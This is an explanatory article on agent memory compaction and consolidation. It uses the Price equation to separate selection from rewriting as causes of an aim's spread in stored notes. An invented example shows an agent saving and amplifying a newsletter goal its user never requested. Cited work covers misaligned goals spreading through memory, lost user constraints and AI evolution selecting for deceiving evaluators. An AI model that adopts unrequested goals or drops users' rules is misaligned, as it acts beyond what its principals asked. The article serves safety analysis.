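# Using the Price Equation to Measure Why Aims Spread or Fade in AI Agent Memory

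## How agents store, retrieve and compress what they remember

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads the text in front of it, chooses an action (such as running a command, searching the web or sending an email), reads the result and chooses again. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on how agents shorten their working text, describes that text as the agent's working state, which accumulates observations, constraints, partial progress and unfinished subgoals at each step. A model can read only a limited number of tokens (word fragments) at once, and this limit is called its context window. The window reaches a million tokens on Anthropic's recent Claude models, but long jobs can still exceed it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of some current agent benchmarks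 averages several hundred thousand tokens, which is more than many models can hold.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and in the systems described here, ordinary use does not change them. Anything an agent learns during use and needs later must therefore be kept as text outside the model. An agent's memory store is the text it keeps this way and can read again. An entry is one separately stored item in it, such as a note or a line in a memory file.

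Agents, or the software around them, periodically shorten and rewrite their stored notes. Each time, a goal recorded in the notes can become more or less common, either because the notes containing it leave more or fewer copies than other notes do, or because the rewriting changes the notes' content. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, splits the total change exactly into these two parts.

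*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that previously well-behaved models may adopt harmful goals in some contexts, and that these goals may then spread while the models are in use. Stored memory is an obvious channel for that spread. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, which Redwood published in 2025, predicted that work on the risk would grow once long-term memory became more central to AI deployments.

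### One note, from writing to rewriting

In an invented example, a bookshop owner asks an agent to tidy the layout of the shop's newsletter and mentions in passing that hardly anyone signs up for it. The agent tidies the layout, but also saves the line "Increase newsletter sign-ups" to its memory.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a feature called auto memory that lets the model decide whether to save notes on the user, the user's corrections, ongoing work and where to find outside information. According to Anthropic, the model bases this decision on whether the information would be useful in a future conversation. It skips anything it could work out from the code or that the user's own instruction files already cover, and in some sessions it saves no notes.

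The note then goes into storage. Claude Code keeps one file per memory, plus an index called MEMORY.md that tracks what is where.

Retrieval chooses which stored notes to give the model for the current task, and a note has no effect until it reaches the model. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of the index, or the first 25 kilobytes if that comes sooner, at the start of every conversation. The model opens the separate files only when it judges that it needs them. If the bookshop line is at line 12 of the index, it loads in every session, but at line 240 it stays on disk and does not load. Cloudflare's *Conversation state and memory*, part of the company's documentation for agent developers, makes a similar distinction between blocks of text that always appear in the prompt and a searchable collection, for which the prompt may show little more than the number of entries. Cloudflare's system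 stores a new note at once, but if the developer has frozen the prompt to save money, the model does not receive the change until the developer refreshes the prompt.

Suppose the bookshop note does load. A month later the owner asks for a new home page, and the agent, having read the note, puts a sign-up box at the top. It then records, "Added sign-up box to home page to grow the newsletter list." The memory now holds two entries that support the same goal instead of one, and the owner asked for neither.

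Work on the home page turns into a long session, the context window fills, and a model writes a summary to work from: "Redesigning home page; newsletter growth is a priority." Some weeks later, a background job goes through the whole store and merges the two overlapping notes into "Newsletter growth is the shop's main marketing goal," which the owner never said. *Agent memory*, an overview of the field from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), warns that when approved instructions and an agent's own inferences are stored together without a clear distinction, an observation can acquire more authority than it should have.

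### Compaction and consolidation

The last two steps of the story are compaction, which shortens a running session, and consolidation, which reorganizes a long-term store between sessions. In compaction, the agent pauses while a model summarizes the conversation so far, then continues with the summary in place of the conversation. In AAIF's distinction, compaction determines what goes into the next model call, while durable memory determines what remains available after the session ends. Here, "compaction round" means one cycle of either process, in which a model usually writes a shorter text that replaces the old one.

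The number of compactions an aim must survive depends on how full the context window is allowed to get before compaction starts. Salle and colleagues report that most agent software compacts at 90 to 95 per cent of the window, though *Slipstream* describes systems that compact well before the context is full. When Salle and colleagues set the trigger at 160,000 tokens, the two OpenAI models they tested compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. At 380,000 tokens, the same two models and Claude Opus 4.6 compacted at most twice.

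A later summary usually builds on an earlier one. When a conversation grows long again, for example, Cloudflare's software gives the model the existing summary to update. The original messages stay in the database, so a developer can still compare them with the summary. That comparison is much harder with OpenAI's API, because compaction returns an encrypted item that OpenAI says is not meant for humans to interpret. Some earlier items may be returned with it in readable form, but anyone looking for an aim in the encrypted item would have to infer its presence from the agent's behaviour.

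Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a feature in research preview that is the clearest current example of consolidation. A "dream" is a background job that reads an existing memory store together with 1 to 100 transcripts of past sessions and writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights drawn from the transcripts. A developer can steer it with general instructions, such as a focus on coding-style preferences, but instructions to change a particular sentence generally have no effect. The job leaves the old store unchanged, so the two versions can be compared. The developer reviews the new store and then attaches it to future sessions or discards it.

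OpenAI's coding agent Codex does something similar on the user's own machine. The feature was off by default in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Once a user switches it on, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then extracts what looks useful and updates its memory files in the background. Users can choose one model for extraction and another for consolidation, so two models may have rewritten an entry before the agent reads it again.

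### What reloads from disk and what survives only in a summary

Some text does not go through the summarizer. Claude Code distinguishes the model's notes from CLAUDE.md files, where users write standing instructions, and how it treats text depends on where the text is. The table combines information from Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, as of May 2026, and the company's documentation from November.

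| Text in a Claude Code session | What happens to it at compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's core instructions) | Stays unchanged, since it is not part of the conversation |
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder, and rules with no path condition | Claude Code reads them again from disk |
| The model's own notes (the start of MEMORY.md) | Claude Code reads them again from disk |
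| CLAUDE.md in subfolders, and rules tied to particular files | Disappear into the summary; the originals load again when the model next works with a matching file |
| Skills (stored procedures) the model has used | Return, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total; the oldest go first |
| Files the model recently read or edited | Up to five return; a file over 5,000 tokens returns only as a path |
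| Instructions the user gave only in conversation | Survive only if the summary includes them |

An instruction in the main CLAUDE.md stays the same word for word through any number of compactions, because no model rewrites it. The same instruction typed into the chat lasts only if each successive summary includes it. Anthropic says this summary covers the user's requests and intent, technical concepts, files, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work. The list has no separate item for standing rules about conduct.

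Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents the same policy through different channels. Compaction did not raise violations when the policy was in the system message, but it did when the policy was a user instruction, a memory entry or the output of a tool. The result for memory entries is consistent with the table, because Chen's entries were in the part of the context that the software compacts, whereas Claude Code fetches the index afresh. Whether a memory entry is safe from the summarizer therefore depends on the product.

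OpenAI similarly advises teams using Codex to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md (an instruction file much like CLAUDE.md) or other checked-in documents, and to treat memories as a recall layer, never as the only source of a rule that must always apply. Reloading a rule does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Anthropic says Claude treats both CLAUDE.md and its own notes as context, and recommends using code to block an action where a rule must hold.

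### Three kinds of aim

From here on, an aim is a stated or implied goal, or a standing rule about conduct, that an entry would lead the agent to act on. "Increase newsletter sign-ups" states an aim, and "Sign-ups this week: 12; target: 50" implies the same one. The definition covers three different cases, and most of the confusion in this subject comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

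The first case is the user's task goal, the thing the user wants done. The second is a user's rule about how to do it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call such a rule a side constraint and illustrate it with a request to email Sarah that the user will be late, but to show the user the draft before sending anything from now on. Telling Sarah is the task. Showing the draft is the side constraint, and it applies to later emails as well. Their test for telling them apart is a good one: take the side constraint away and the task is still intact, but different behaviour becomes acceptable. (An organization's policy belongs here too, even if no individual user wrote it.)

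The third case is a goal the agent wrote for itself, like the bookshop note. If the owner had typed "increase newsletter sign-ups" as an instruction, the same words would have been a task goal. Telling the cases apart therefore requires a record of where each entry came from, not just its wording or the file it is in. For example, when a user tells Claude Code to remember always to use a certain tool, the model saves that rule among its own notes.

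Existing experiments mostly concern the first two cases. Wang and colleagues measure side constraints. In one test they asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told, and then checked whether the rule survived compaction. Chen's policies, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, are also rules about conduct. Salle and colleagues cover both cases. Among 269 constraints from real coding sessions, instructions about how to work and what to leave alone were lost in compaction about six times as often as specifications of what to build.

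*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) is further from the third case than it sounds. In one of its experiments, the experimenters assign both goals. An agent first pursues profit for 15 steps. The experimenters then rewrite the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal, and watch for ten more steps whether the agent's own earlier messages pull it back to profit. The nearest thing to a test of self-formed aims is a small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026). It gave an agent an edited description of itself that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let it build up memories under that description from users who rewarded speed and confidence. It then restored the original description but kept the memories, to see whether the agent's behaviour would return to where it started. This isolates the effect of accumulated memory, but the experimenter chose the trait and wrote the description, so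 the experiment did not test a goal the agent had formed itself.

That leaves the third case without a direct measurement. A self-written goal phrased like a task might survive compaction about as well as a task goal does, since the summary is meant to let the agent continue its work, but this is only a guess. Figures for users' rules should not be used as an estimate for this case.

### Why counting an aim does not explain its spread

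Counting the entries that carry an aim before and after each round is the obvious way to monitor a store. This can detect a change in their number but can't identify what caused it.

Suppose the bookshop agent's store holds ten notes both before and after consolidation, but the number carrying the sign-ups aim rises from two to four. The consolidation job might have dropped two unrelated notes and copied each sign-ups note, unchanged, into a second file. Or it might have kept all ten notes and added the aim to two of them while rewriting, so that "Draft the December issue" became "Draft the December issue to attract new subscribers." The counts are the same either way, but the remedies differ. If the job copied notes, the remedy is to remove duplicates or change the rule for what the job keeps. If it added the aim while rewriting, removing duplicates would do nothing, because the problem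 is in the model that rewrites the notes or in its prompt.

The right fix also depends on the cause when a rule fades. If "never email customers without approval" falls from four entries to two because the job deleted two of them, the developer needs to protect entries of that kind from deletion. If all four entries are still there but two now read "check with the owner about large mailings", keeping more entries won't help, and the software should instead carry the rule forward word for word. A steady count can hide both kinds of change. In every round, each note with the sign-ups aim might be copied twice while the rewriting strips the aim out of half the copies, leaving the total the same. If the developer then fixed only the rewriting, the number of notes with that aim would start to double each round.

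Biologists have long faced this problem with traits that spread through a population while inheritance alters them, and the Price equation is their standard way of separating the two effects. Researchers have since applied it to culture, learning algorithms and model training. No published application to agent memory has turned up. A renewed search in early December 2026, limited to preprints from 2025 onward, found only related work. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026), the top result, examines what a memory is worth to an agent rather than why the memory's contents change. The search could have missed a paper, particularly one that uses the same decomposition under another name.

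## The Price equation and a calculation by hand

George Price was a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory in London. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) gave a short formula for how much selection changes the frequency of a gene from one generation to the next. The paper also applies the formula outside genetics. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, the formula gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and the students who finish. If the students' IQs also change during the course, the calculation needs a second term. People now call the version with both terms the Price equation, and Price published a more general treatment of it in 1972.

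*The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), written in about 1971 and published two decades after Price's death, argues that selection is the same process in chemistry, commerce and language as in genetics. It happens whenever the amount left of each item is non-randomly related to some property of the items, whether or not anyone prefers that property. Items that leave nothing behind stay in the calculation as "empty packages". If a consolidation job deletes a note, that note is an empty package with a copy number of zero.

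*The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates both terms with a shopper who buys the best of three apples, which have quality scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Average quality rises from 0.5 among the three apples to 0.9 for the one bought, and all of that +0.4 change comes from selection. If the shopper bruises every apple while choosing, lowering each score by 0.05, the apple bought scores 0.85. Selection is still +0.4, but the other term is now −0.05.

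### Deriving the equation

Take a memory store just before a compaction round. Each old entry has an aim score z (1 if it carries the aim, 0 if not) and a copy number w, the number of descendants it has in the new store. Write z′ for the average aim score of those descendants, and Δz for the difference z′ − z. E(…) means the average over all the old entries, so the old aim frequency is p = E(z). Assume for now that each new entry descends from exactly one old entry. (Merged entries have several ancestors and brand-new entries have none, so both need extra rules.)

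An old entry with w descendants, whose average score is z′, contributes w × z′ to the total score of the new store. Adding up these contributions and dividing by the number of new entries gives the new aim frequency, p′:

p′ = E(w z′) / mean w

By definition z′ = z + Δz, so the average splits in two:

p′ = E(w z) / mean w + E(w Δz) / mean w

Now subtract the old frequency p from both sides, writing it on the right as (mean w × p) / mean w so that it fits over the same denominator:

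Δp = [E(w z) − mean w × p] / mean w + E(w Δz) / mean w

The expression in square brackets is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance. So:

**Δp = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w Δz) / mean w**

The selection term is Cov(w, z) / mean w, and the transmission term is E(w Δz) / mean w. The derivation does not depend on why some entries leave more copies or how the model rewrites them.

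Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. To calculate it here, we multiply how far each entry's copy number is above or below average by how far its aim score is above or below average, then average these products over all entries. The covariance is positive if entries with the aim leave more descendants on average than other entries, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if they leave the same number. A job that deletes exactly half of the carriers and half of the other entries therefore produces no selection. Dividing by mean w removes the effect of the store growing or shrinking as a whole.

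The transmission term averages the changes in aim score, giving more weight to entries with more descendants. As Frank (2011) explains in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, a parent that reproduces little contributes little to the average change in the population. In a memory store, a distorted note that the job copies five times affects the new frequency five times as much as one that it copies once.

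By convention, z′ refers to the descendants of a particular old entry, whatever they now look like. If "Increase newsletter sign-ups" becomes "Maintain newsletter", the new note still counts as a descendant of a carrier, even though it no longer carries the aim.

### Ten notes

Suppose the bookshop agent has ten notes, four of which carry the sign-ups aim, and a consolidation job rewrites the store.

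| Old note | Aim score (z) | Descendants (w) | Descendants with the aim | Average score of descendants (z′) | Change (Δz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 to 8 | 0 | 1 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | 0 | none | no descendants | no descendants |

The new store also has ten notes, so mean w is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing. Three of the new notes carry the aim, so the aim frequency fell from 0.40 to 0.30.

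To calculate the selection term, we multiply each note's deviation from the average number of descendants by its deviation from the average aim score, then average the products. A carrier's aim score is 0.6 above the average of 0.4, and every other note's is 0.4 below it. Notes 1 and 2 each have one descendant more than average, so each contributes 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Notes 9 and 10 each have one fewer, so each contributes (−1) × (−0.4) = 0.4. The other six have the average number and contribute nothing. The total is 2.0, and dividing by ten gives a selection term of **+0.20**. Deleting the two unrelated notes accounts for 0.08 of this, even though those deletions did nothing to the sign-ups notes.

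To get the transmission term, we multiply each note's change by its number of descendants. The product is 2 × (−0.5) for each of notes 1 and 2, 1 × (−1) for note 3, and zero for the rest. These add up to −3, and dividing by the 10 descendants gives **−0.30**. The two terms add up to −0.10, the change in the actual store.

So an aim that became rarer was nevertheless leaving more copies than its competitors, and the whole of the loss came from rewriting.

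(A practical warning: many statistics packages divide by one less than the number of entries when they calculate a covariance, because they assume the data are a sample. Here that would give 0.22 instead of 0.20, and the terms would no longer add up. The Price equation needs the version that divides by the full number.)

The size of the selection term depends on how common the aim already is, as well as on how differently the job treats carriers. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* recounts that Price had become disappointed with the equation by 1973, and told the biologist W. D. Hamilton that it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. With scores of 0 and 1, the difficulty is easy to see, because the selection term equals

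p × (1 − p) × (average w of carriers − average w of non-carriers) / mean w

In the example, carriers leave 1.5 descendants on average and other notes leave about 0.67. If only one note in ten carried the aim, the same copy numbers would give a selection term of +0.10 instead of +0.20. If every note carried it, the term would be zero. A comparison of two memory stores should therefore also report the average copy numbers of carriers and non-carriers, because the selection term can be smaller even when the job doesn't copy the two groups more equally.

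### Loss and gain

When an entry either carries the aim or doesn't, the transmission term has a simpler form. Let p_s be the aim frequency after selection, meaning the share of new entries that descend from carriers. It is the frequency the aim would have had if every descendant had kept its ancestor's score. The loss rate u is the share of carriers' descendants that lack the aim, and the gain rate v is the share of non-carriers' descendants that have acquired it. Each loss lowers the total score by one and each gain raises it by one, so:

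**transmission = −u × p_s + v × (1 − p_s)**

In the ten-note store, six of the ten new notes descend from carriers, so p_s is 0.6. Three of those six have lost the aim, so u is 0.5. No other note has acquired it, so v is 0. The formula gives −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.30, as before.

Frank (2011) reviews a classic population genetics model that is a special case of this. In the model, normal genes mutate into a harmful form and never mutate back, so only the gain term for the harmful form remains. The calculation for memory needs both terms, because a summarizer can drop an aim from one note and write it into another. Suppose one of the four descendants of notes 5 to 8 had acquired the sign-ups aim. Then v would be 0.25 and transmission would be −0.30 + 0.10 = −0.20, which would cancel the selection term and leave the aim frequency at 0.40.

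The formula also shows that the transmission term depends on selection, which makes it a poor measure of how faithfully a model rewrites notes. If carriers and non-carriers had left equal numbers of descendants, p_s would have been 0.4, and the same loss rate of 0.5 would have produced a transmission term of −0.20. The extra −0.10 arises because selection had increased the aim's share before the notes were rewritten, so there was more of it to lose. For comparing two summarizers, u and v are better measures.

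### A different way to split the same change

The total change of −0.10 is a fact about the two stores. The division into +0.20 and −0.30 depends partly on a convention. Frank (1997), in *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis*, grouped the same quantities differently:

Δp = Cov(w, z′) / mean w + E(Δz)

Here the covariance uses the descendants' scores instead of the ancestors', and the average change gives every old entry the same weight, however many descendants it has. Notes 9 and 10 have no descendants to score, so we treat them as unchanged. The changes across the ten notes add up to −2, so E(Δz) is −0.20. The average of w × z′ is 0.30 and the average of z′ is 0.20, so the covariance is +0.10. The total is still −0.10, but selection now looks half as strong and transmission a third weaker.

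The gap comes from an overlap between selection and transmission. In this store, the notes with more descendants also tended to be the ones that lost the aim. The standard form counts that overlap as transmission, and the alternative counts it as selection.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, reports that the philosopher Samir Okasha strongly favoured the alternative because it puts every effect of copy number in one term and leaves a pure measure of transmission in the other. Frank himself thinks that each form suits different problems, and that the alternative is convenient when mutation works independently of reproductive success. A developer who ran the rewriting model on every old note, including those due for deletion, could use E(Δz) to measure what the model does to a typical note.

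The alternative form has a serious problem in an ordinary memory log. A deleted note has no descendants, so its z′, an average over descendants, is undefined. Price (1970) dealt with this by stipulating that a parent without offspring counts as unchanged, which is the rule used above. The stipulation is harmless in the standard form, where the change is multiplied by a copy number of zero, but it affects the answer in the alternative form. Suppose an analyst guessed that the model would have added the sign-ups aim to notes 9 and 10 if it had rewritten them instead of deleting them. The alternative split would become −0.10 for selection and zero for transmission, so a guess about rewrites that were never made would flip the sign of the selection term.

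Frank gives a biological example of the problem. Most animals in a population pass on a trait without bias, while a few very sick ones would pass it on with a strong bias if they reproduced, but they don't. The unweighted average includes the sick animals' bias even though it never occurs in any actual offspring. Compaction is largely meant to remove text, so entries without descendants are common, and the standard form is therefore the better default.

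Another advantage of the standard split is that, when scores are 0 or 1, its terms do not depend on which carriers' descendants lost the aim. If notes 3 and 4 had both lost it, along with one copy of note 1, there would still be three losses among six descendants, and the standard terms would still be +0.20 and −0.30. The alternative terms would change to +0.15 and −0.25.

### Several aims at once

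Scoring one aim at a time doesn't show what replaces it. Mann derives a version of the equation for categories, where each item belongs to exactly one type. This version gives the change in every type's share. In Mann's example, a shop has equal numbers of red, green and blue balls. A child takes only the red ones, so selection changes the shares by +2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. If half of the red balls then turn green, transmission changes the shares by −1/2, +1/2 and 0.

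The same calculation works for competing aims. Suppose three of the six bookshop notes without the sign-ups aim carry a rival aim, "Send customers fewer emails", and each leaves one descendant. The other three notes carry neither aim, and the job deletes two of them. Of the three copies that lose the sign-ups aim, two carry the rival aim and one carries neither.

| | Sign-ups | Fewer emails | Neither |
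|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Selection | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Transmission | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Share after | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The rival aim is now the most common one in the store, although the notes carrying it left no extra copies. All of its growth came from rewriting notes that had carried the opposite aim. A developer who saw only the sign-ups column would know that rewriting was removing that aim, but not that it was replacing it with the rival aim.

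Mann concedes that the categorical equation contains the same numbers as separate yes-or-no calculations for each type, stacked together. Its advantage is that it requires each item to have exactly one type, so every row of changes must add up to zero. This requirement can be awkward for memory, since one note may tell an agent both to grow the list and to email people less. Such notes need either a "both" category or separate scores for the two aims.

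### An identity, not a theory

The Price equation is true of any data that fit its definitions, so no memory store could violate or confirm it. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, recounts a complaint by van Veelen and colleagues that the equation is correct but unhelpful, like a footballer's quip that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that answer. On this view, the equation is useful as a general definition of selection, but predicting how a particular population will change requires a further model.

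The ten notes show why both sides have a point. Suppose the software identifies each note's ancestor by comparing texts. The three descendants that lost the sign-ups aim no longer resemble their real ancestors, so the software assigns them to notes without the aim. Notes with the aim then appear to have three descendants, all of which kept it, and the other notes appear to have seven. The selection term comes out at −0.10 and the transmission term at zero. These terms add up to the observed change, but both are wrong. A developer relying on them would start protecting sign-ups notes from deletion, even though the job had not deleted any.

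So checking that the terms add up only tests the arithmetic. If they don't add up, an entry is missing from the record or someone has used the wrong covariance. Given a correct ancestry, the equation shows how much of the change came from unequal copying and how much from altered content, but not why the copying was unequal. Price's essay illustrates this with a prospector who picks out rocks for their visible gold and also ends up with more silver, if the two metals occur together.

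Frank (2012) distinguishes two ways of using the equation. An analyst can start from two populations and the ancestry linking them, then work backwards to the copy numbers and the changes, as with the ten notes. Or a theorist can assume rules for copying and change and work forwards to a prediction, which is only as reliable as those rules.

Recent work on machine learning includes both general rewritings and forward models. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the selection term as the product of how much a set of parameters varies and how steeply performance rises with each parameter. The transmission term becomes a "bias" that moves the parameters directly, such as momentum from earlier training steps, and Frank adds a separate term for random noise. Gradient descent, the popular training method Adam and Bayesian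 updating all fit this pattern. Frank describes the result as a notational partition that is useful because it makes the methods comparable. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same selection and transmission terms for language model training.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) works forwards from a model in which AI programs design their successors. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and this amount is the program's fitness. Harris first derives the Price equation for ordinary biological evolution, using the frequencies after selection but before mutation, which correspond to p_s. If the trait is fitness, the selection term equals the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, so it cannot be negative. Without mutation, average fitness therefore cannot fall.

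Self-designing programs lose that guarantee, because a program may design a successor quite unlike itself. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program in a single line designs a less fit one, and fitness can fall to zero. To show that fitness approaches the highest reachable value, Harris must assume that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. If real capability and deceiving human evaluators both add to a program's fitness, the model predicts that evolution will select for both. These conclusions depend on assumptions about how programs reproduce, and none follows from the Price equation alone.

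## Choosing the unit, the aim score and the ancestry

The bookshop example was unusually simple because each of the ten notes was one item, each either carried the sign-ups aim or did not, and every new note had exactly one ancestor. In the essay *What is cultural evolution like?*, Nettle (2017) lists what an analyst needs before the Price equation can be useful: a clearly defined population of individuals, a way to identify which individuals descend from which, and traits to measure. For a memory store, the analyst must choose a unit, an ancestry and an aim score. Each choice can change the size of the two terms, and some can move the whole change from one term to the other, so the analyst should make these choices before seeing the results.

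### What counts as one item

Suppose the bookshop agent has three one-line notes: "Increase newsletter sign-ups", "The shop closes at six on Sundays" and "Product photos go in the images folder". A consolidation job merges them into one note, "Sunday closing at six; product photos in the images folder". The aim frequency falls from 1/3 to zero, a change of −1/3.

If the unit is the statement, the sign-ups statement left no descendants and the other two left one each, so the mean copy number is 2/3. The covariance between copy number and aim score is −2/9, and dividing by 2/3 gives a selection term of −1/3. Neither surviving statement's score changed, so the transmission term is zero.

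If the unit is the whole store, the one old store has a score of 1/3 and its one descendant has a score of zero. With only one parent, copy numbers can't differ, so selection is zero and transmission is −1/3. The result is the same if the analyst treats the three notes as equal parents of the merged note. Each note then has a copy number of 1/3, so selection is again zero. The score changes by −1 between the sign-ups note and its descendant, which lacks the aim, and by zero for the other two notes, so transmission, the average change, is −1/3.

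| Unit | Copy numbers | Selection | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0, 1, 1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Whole store | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Three notes as equal parents of one note | 1/3 each | 0 | −1/3 |

None of these results is wrong, because "the job deleted the sign-ups line" and "the job rewrote the store without the sign-ups line" describe the same event. So a claim such as "this summarizer loses aims through selection" means little unless we specify the unit.

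Statements are a good unit for studying a summarizer that keeps some lines and drops others, because the selection term then shows which lines it tends to keep. But someone has to divide the text into statements, and this can distort its meaning. "Grow the mailing list, but only with people who ask to join" could be one statement or two. If the analyst splits it at the comma, losing the second half looks like deleting a separate item, even though it changes what the first half would lead the agent to do.

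Entries require less judgement, since the software already stores them separately. Claude Code, for example, keeps one file per memory, so deleting or copying a memory deletes or copies a file. But a session summary is a single block of text with no entries to count. Entries also vary in length, and a one-line note ordinarily counts as much as a page. Price's framework can account for these differences because, as Mann explains, each item has a share of the population. For flasks of a chemical solution, that share is the volume in each flask. An analyst could similarly weight entries by their number of tokens, and the aim frequency would then be a share of the text rather than of the entries.

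The whole store is a sensible unit when there are many stores and some leave more copies than others. A company might copy one agent's memory to every new agent it sets up, or developers might discard some of the stores that Anthropic's "dreams" produce. When one store has one successor, though, selection is zero because of the unit chosen, so the zero is not evidence that selection is absent. Nettle makes the same point about experiments in which people pass a story along a chain. Every participant has exactly one cultural ancestor and one descendant, so there can be no selection.

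The old and new units don't have to be of the same kind. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* (Rice, 2008) gives the example of a mated pair as the ancestor and a single offspring as the descendant. The messages in a conversation can be the ancestors of the lines in its summary. Rice also allows an ancestor to count among its own descendants if it is still there later. By this rule, a note that the job leaves alone has a copy number of 1.

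### Two levels at once

The split depends on the unit, so it is safest to report it at two levels. Price's more general 1972 treatment provides the mathematics, which Frank calls the recursive form of the equation. Biologists mostly use this form for animals that live in groups.

Take statements inside files. At the level of files, the transmission term contains the change in each file's average aim score. That average is taken over statements, so the Price equation applies again inside the file. The nested form is:

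**Δp = Cov(W, Z) / mean W + E(W × (S + T)) / mean W**

Here Z is a file's aim frequency and W is the average copy number of its statements. S and T are the ordinary selection and transmission terms, calculated using only the statements in that file. (The averages over files weight each file by the number of statements it had at the start.)

Suppose the bookshop agent has a marketing file and an operations file, with 30 statements in each. Consolidation reduces the 60 statements to 20, each with one ancestor.

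| | Marketing file | Operations file | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old statements | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Old statements with the aim | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Descendants | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Descendants of statements with the aim | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Descendants that still have the aim | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The aim frequency falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The marketing file, where 60 per cent of statements had the aim, held half of the old statements but supplies three quarters of the new ones. The operations file, where 20 per cent had it, supplies the remaining quarter. If nothing had changed within the files, the new frequency would have been 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50, so selection between files is +0.10.

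Within the marketing file, however, the job mostly dropped the sign-ups statements. Only 6 of the file's 15 descendants come from them, so the aim's frequency there fell from 0.6 to 0.4. Multiplying that change of −0.2 by the file's three-quarter share gives **−0.15** for selection within files. The operations file adds nothing to this term, because one in five of its descendants comes from a statement with the aim, the same proportion as before. The job then rewrote that one descendant without the aim, so the aim's frequency in the operations file fell from 0.2 to zero. Multiplying that change by the file's one-quarter share gives **−0.05** for the rewriting term.

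An analyst who used only files would report selection of +0.10 and transmission of −0.20, while one who used only statements would report −0.05 for each. The two results differ even on whether selection favoured the aim, and only the nested form shows why. The job kept more of the file that was rich in sign-ups statements, but it removed sign-ups statements within that file.

Biology has similar conflicts between levels. Frank describes yeasts in which shortened mitochondrial genomes copy themselves faster than complete ones, so they can take over inside a cell even though they make the cell less fit. If the unit is the cell, the takeover counts as transmission, because it changes what the cell passes on. Frank also points out that the more rounds of selection happen within groups for each round between groups, the more the changes within groups dominate. If a store goes through dozens of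 compaction rounds before a developer copies or discards it, most of the change at the level of stores will probably appear as transmission.

For a single agent, statements within entries are usually the best pair of levels, because each of the three terms then corresponds to a different repair: protecting whole entries from deletion, instructing the summarizer to include a certain kind of line, or having the software copy the line word for word. For a company with many agents, entries within stores may be more useful. Frank warns that the mathematics works for any grouping, although most groupings mean nothing. Grouping notes by their first letter, for example, would also produce terms that add up. Each group should be something that the software or its users keep, copy or discard as a whole.

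The nested form groups only the old units, so a group's descendants do not have to stay together. The form still works when a job merges the two files into one.

### Scoring the aim

The simplest option is to score each unit 1 or 0. The aim frequency is then an ordinary proportion, and the loss and gain rates u and v are defined only for such scores. But this scoring needs a cut-off, and it hides any weakening of the aim that doesn't cross it.

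Suppose a store has two notes about approval: "Never email customers without approval" and "Check with the owner about large mailings". A consolidation job deletes the first and copies the second twice, which replaces a firm rule with a looser one. If both notes score 1, the aim frequency is 1 before and after, and both terms are zero, so the measurement doesn't show this change. If the stricter note scores 1 and the looser one 0.4, the average falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the selection term is −0.30.

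However, someone has to choose the scale for graded scores, and scoring the looser note 0.4 rather than 0.6 changes the size of both terms. The things being scored also need a real order. In Mann's example of the child who picks only the red balls, the average falls if red, green and blue are numbered 0, 1 and 2, rises if the order is reversed, and stays the same under a third order. Different aims, like the colours, have no natural order, so each needs its own score or category, but different strengths of one aim can share a scale.

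An average can also stay the same while the contents of a store change. A summarizer that turned both "never" and "preferably not" into "usually not" might leave the average strength about the same while removing the firm rules. Mann suggests applying the Price equation a second time to detect this kind of narrowing, scoring each item by its squared distance from the average.

The most direct score is an entry's effect on behaviour, since an aim is defined as something the entry would lead the agent to act on. An analyst gives the same model the same tasks with and without the entry, then subtracts the rate of the behaviour without it from the rate with it. If the agent adds a sign-up box to 70 per cent of pages with the entry and 10 per cent without it, the entry scores 0.6. This method detects implied aims, such as "Sign-ups this week: 12; target: 50", and gives a low score to an entry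 that mentions the newsletter but doesn't influence the agent.

It also has several problems:

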